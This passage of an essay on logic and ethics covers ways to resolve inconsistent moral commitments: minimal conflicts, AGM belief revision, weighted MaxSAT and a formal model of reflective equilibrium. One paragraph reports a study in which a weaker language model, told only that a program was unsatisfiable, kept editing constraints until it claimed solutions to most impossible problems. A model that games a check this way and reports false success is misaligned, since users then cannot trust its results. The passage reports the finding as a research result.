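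Minimality also provides a simple test of an explanation, which must include every statement in the conflict. Suppose a model generates this explanation for the guest: "You say animals shouldn't suffer, but you want to eat this roast, which made one suffer." It leaves out F2, and the other three statements are compatible, so it doesn't describe a contradiction. A program can apply the test by requiring the model to label each statement it uses and rejecting any explanation that omits one.

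Sarkar used minimal conflicts to help a language model check its own translations. The model translated 77 problems, such as work schedules and seating plans, into ASP. When a program had no solution, the model received the minimal conflict and had to determine whether it had mistranslated a constraint in it or the problem was impossible. In one work schedule, the seven conflicting constraints were the staffing requirement for the last day and the limits on how much each of six people could work. The model had made the staffing requirement stricter than it was in the text, and corrected it.

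When a weaker model received only the solver's error message, it kept editing and ended up with a "solution" to 79% of the impossible problems. When it received the minimal conflict, this fell to 7%. There were only 14 such problems, and a stronger model invented no solutions with either kind of feedback. Still, if a language model revising formulas of moral commitments learns only that the set is "unsat", it may change the formulas until a real contradiction disappears.

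## Choosing what to revise

The dinner guest can restore consistency in four minimal ways. They can give up A1 (the duty not to cause serious animal suffering that is easily avoidable), F1 (eating the roast causes serious animal suffering), F2 (the suffering is easily avoidable), or both A2 and A3 (the permission and the duty to eat the roast). A solver can find these repairs, but consistency alone doesn't show which is best. Choosing the repair that gives up the fewest statements doesn't help, because three of the four give up only one, and the count depends on how the analyst divided the text into sentences.

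The list also contains only deletions, but people often narrow a principle instead, for example by keeping A1 for every meal except those they have promised to eat. It also omits changes to the logic or the translation, though either may be wrong.

### What can give way

Evidence about a commitment comes mostly from the speaker's other judgments. An analyst can ask how confident the guest is in A1, whether they apply it to other meals, and whether they would still accept A2 away from the dinner table. A1's generality is not enough reason to keep it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reflective equilibrium notes, Rawls thought that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, so a firm verdict on one case can count against a principle.

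Evidence for or against the factual premise comes from how farms treat pigs. New facts can also lead people to change their principles. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, summarize an example from Manuel Cordes about the British legal principle against reopening a decided case. After DNA testing arrived, the principle conflicted with people's convictions about particular cases and was revised. Cordes also thinks that when the evidence favors neither of two factual beliefs, a person may adopt the one that fits their moral beliefs better. That rule would be risky for the guest, who could deny that pigs suffer whenever the research was inconclusive.

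The speaker can revise the logic if they reject one of its principles for reasons that go beyond the present conflict. Rejecting axiom D and agglomeration would only partly repair the guest's commitments, because A1 would still contradict A2. A weaker logic also blocks inferences among all the guest's other commitments.

The analyst should usually check the translation first, by comparing each formula with what the speaker meant. If a formula is wrong, there may be no real conflict, and the speaker could give up a principle needlessly. The check is also quick, since a minimal conflict usually involves only a few sentences. False alarms can be common. In the earlier calculation, 12 of 30 flags were false.

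One objection is that this order favors consistency. An analyst who rereads formulas only after the solver returns "unsat" will find errors that create conflicts but not errors that hide them. A guest facing a contradiction also has a motive to say they meant something else. To reduce these problems, the analyst can recheck some formulas that aren't part of any conflict and ask the guest what A1 covers before mentioning A2. If the guest's account of A1 changes only after they hear about the conflict, the analyst should consider recording a change of mind instead of a translation error.

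### Belief revision

The best-known formal theory of such choices is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes its three operations on a set of beliefs *K*. Expansion adds a sentence, contraction removes one, and revision adds a sentence while removing whatever would contradict it. To revise by *p*, one contracts by ¬*p* and then adds *p*.

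Contraction requires more than deleting *p* from the list, because other beliefs may still imply it. AGM therefore uses remainders, which are subsets of *K* that don't imply *p* but would if any other member of *K* were added back. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the person keeps the beliefs that all of them share.

In the original theory, *K* contains everything that follows from it. That doesn't work for the guest, whose commitments are inconsistent and so imply every sentence. Any two inconsistent people would have the same *K*, and nothing in it would show what each had believed. Later versions use a belief base, which lists only the beliefs a person holds independently. To make an inconsistent base consistent, one contracts it by a contradiction. The guest's remainders are then what is left after each of the four repairs:

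- {A2, A3, F1, F2}
- {A1, A2, A3, F2}
- {A1, A2, A3, F1}
- {A1, F1, F2}

If the guest selects all four remainders, they keep no statements, because none is in every remainder. If they trust the facts and select only the remainders that contain both F1 and F2, they keep those facts but lose every commitment about the roast. Selecting a single remainder keeps more statements, but the guest needs a reason to prefer it.

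Gärdenfors proposed that people give up their least entrenched beliefs first. A belief is more entrenched if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, so scientists should generally give up a single factual claim before a law of nature. If *p* implies *q*, then *q* must be at least as entrenched as *p*, since nobody can consistently give up *q* and keep *p*. In standard deontic logic, the duty (A3) implies the permission (A2), so the permission must be at least as entrenched as the duty.

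Suppose the guest's order, from least to most entrenched, is A3, A2, A1, F2, F1. A simple rule is to remove the least entrenched member of each minimal conflict. The guest therefore removes A2 from {A1, A2, F1, F2} and A3 from {A1, A3, F1, F2}, keeps A1, and doesn't eat the roast.

AGM revision always accepts the new sentence. If the guest had held A1 to A3 before learning about the farm, they would have to accept F1 and F2 and revise their commitments. Other kinds of revision allow the person to reject the new sentence. In semi-revision, the person adds the new sentence and then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some older ones. In David Makinson's screened revision, the person protects a core of beliefs and rejects any new sentence that contradicts it.

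### Adding up weights

Weighted MaxSAT replaces the ranking with a numerical weight for each statement. The solver looks for the satisfiable subset with the greatest total weight, or equivalently the repair with the smallest. The analyst can mark some statements as hard, so no repair may remove them.

Suppose the weights are 10 for A1, 5 for A2, 4 for A3, 14 for F1 and 11 for F2. They follow the entrenchment ranking above. The table shows the total weight of the statements each repair revises and what happens when one weight changes.

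| Weights | {A1} | {F1} | {F2} | {A2, A3} | Cheapest repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 10 | 14 | 11 | 9 | give up A2 and A3 |
| A2 rises from 5 to 7 | 10 | 14 | 11 | 11 | give up A1 |
| F2 falls from 11 to 8 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 9 | give up F2 |

A change of two or three points in the weights produces a different MaxSAT answer each time. The entrenchment rule gives the first answer in all three rows, because A2 and A3 remain the least entrenched commitments in their conflicts. The methods disagree because MaxSAT adds weights, so two weaker commitments can outweigh a stronger one.

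Few people could say whether their belief in a permission deserves a weight of 5 or 7, so reporting the threshold is more informative. With the other weights as stated, the guest should give up A2 and A3 only if their combined weight is below 10. The analyst can then ask the guest whether they would give up both to keep A1.

The result also depends on what counts as a separate commitment. If the guest believes that they may eat the roast only because they promised to, A2 follows from A3 and needs no separate weight. The repair {A2, A3} then becomes {A3}, whose weight of 4 is the lowest in every row.

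Weights for facts and weights for commitments also measure different things. If the guest cared twice as much about A1, A2 and A3, those weights would be 20, 10 and 8, and the repair with the lowest total weight would be to give up F2, with a total of 11. Caring more about animals and promises would then lead the guest to conclude that the suffering was hard to avoid. To prevent this, an analyst can make well-supported facts hard constraints, so that the solver can drop only commitments. F2 is a borderline case, since "easily" is partly a moral judgment.

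### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Both methods start from a conflict and remove statements until it is gone. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) formalize a broader aim in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. Their model has a fixed pool of sentences and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person has a set of commitments *C* and a theory *T*, which is a set of principles meant to systematize those commitments. The theory must be consistent. The commitments cannot include both a sentence and its negation, but they can contain less obvious contradictions.

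A combination of commitments and theory receives three scores between 0 and 1:

- Account, *A*, is higher the more closely the commitments match what the theory implies.
- Systematicity, *S*, is higher when few principles imply many sentences.
- Faithfulness, *F*, is higher the more of the initial commitments *C*₀ the person keeps.

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

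*Z* = α_A·*A*(*C*, *T*) + α_S·*S*(*T*) + α_F·*F*(*C*|*C*₀).

Starting from *C*₀, the person chooses the theory that gives the highest *Z*, then the commitments that give the highest *Z* with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates this with four sentences about sacrificing one person to save five:

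- *s*₁: A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages.
- *s*₂: A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
- *s*₃: A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
- *s*₄: One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

The principle *s*₄ implies *s*₁, *s*₃ and ¬*s*₂. Someone who starts with *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ has consistent commitments, so a program that only deletes conflicting statements would change nothing. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the model instead leads them to adopt *s*₄ and deny that the bystander may divert the trolley.

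We can see why by comparing two outcomes. In the first, the person adopts *s*₄ and everything it implies. In the second, they keep their three verdicts, treat each as a principle, and deny *s*₄. Account is perfect in both. Beisbart and colleagues calculate the other scores by subtracting a squared fraction from 1. In the first outcome, the person has given up one initial commitment in a pool of four sentences, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375. In the second, the theory has three principles, two more than the minimum of one, and implies four sentences, so systematicity is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75.

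| Outcome | *A* | *S* | *F* | *Z* with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | *Z* with weights 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt *s*₄, deny *s*₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 | 0.972 |
| Keep all three verdicts, deny *s*₄ | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.988 |

With the second set of weights, which favors faithfulness over systematicity, the person keeps the verdict about the trolley. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether reflective equilibrium itself requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose them.

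Even when commitments conflict, the model can give a different result from deletion. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, two of four commitments contradict each other, so deleting either would restore consistency. But a single principle implies one of these two and both of the others. The best outcome adds that principle, keeps the three commitments it implies and drops the fourth. However, the original model gives every commitment the same importance, so it cannot represent a guest who is much surer of A1 than of A2. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add.

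### What simulations of the model found

The model doesn't always remove contradictions. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran it and three variants on randomly generated arguments with many different weights. According to their chapter *Consistency*, when the initial commitments were inconsistent, the final ones were too in 50.1% of the original model's best-scoring outcomes. When the initial commitments were consistent, the final ones were inconsistent in 5.3%. This is possible because only the theory has to be consistent, and keeping contradictory commitments can gain more in faithfulness than it loses in account.

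Two variants use penalties that grow in proportion to the number of mismatches instead of with its square. Their best outcomes were always consistent when account had more weight than faithfulness, but always kept any initial contradictions when it had less.

Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the model with a much simpler rule: keep the commitments if they are consistent, and otherwise give up one at random. The model removed inconsistencies better than this rule with one set of weights and worse with another. It generally did well when account and systematicity were weighted heavily.

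Freivogel (2023) tested whether people who revise their commitments reach the same result. He counted only full equilibria, the best-scoring outcomes in which the commitments are exactly what the theory implies. Of 13,621 starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium, 10,440 led to only one. From the rest, the same person could reach different results depending on how they resolved ties. When two people started with different commitments and each had only one possible result, the results were identical in 648 of 2,444 pairs. Many other pairs moved closer together, and the share of pairs with compatible commitments rose from 7% to 31%.

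These simulations used small pools of sentences without content, so the percentages don't predict how often real people would agree. But the simulations show that the method can leave one person with several acceptable ways to resolve a conflict. An analyst using the model should therefore report all the best outcomes, along with the weights that produce them.

### Keeping the conflict

The guest could also keep every statement. One reason is that they aren't yet sure which one is wrong, and a hasty deletion could remove a good principle. They can then accept only what follows from every remainder.

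Accepting only what follows from every remainder gives the guest more than keeping only the statements that all the remainders share, which left nothing. Three of the remainders imply O*e* and the fourth implies O¬*e*. All four therefore imply O*e*∨O¬*e*, so the guest can conclude that eating the roast is not morally optional, but not whether the duty is to eat it or not to eat it. Accepting whatever follows from at least one remainder would be no better, since the guest would then accept both duties.

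The guest may also keep the conflict because they regard it as a genuine dilemma, as Williams and Marcus allowed. This would justify keeping A1 and A3 in a logic that permits conflicting duties, but not A1 and A2, because calling an act both forbidden and permitted doesn't describe two competing duties.

Critics reply that moral commitments should guide action, and that a person who accepts both O*e* and O¬*e* does wrong whatever they do. A defender can separate what to believe from what to do tonight. With the original weights, eating violates A1 (weight 10), while leaving the roast violates A3 (weight 4), so the guest could leave the roast, apologize to the host and still believe that promises bind. Raising the weight of A2 from 5 to 7 would not affect this choice, because not eating doesn't violate a permission, even though the same change removed A1 from the MaxSAT solution.

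However, if A1 outweighs A3, the guest was never in a genuine dilemma on the usual definition, because one requirement overrides the other. The critic can then say that the guest has revised A3 after all, from a duty to a reason that can be outweighed. If the weights are equal, the objection remains, and the guest has to choose without guidance from either commitment.
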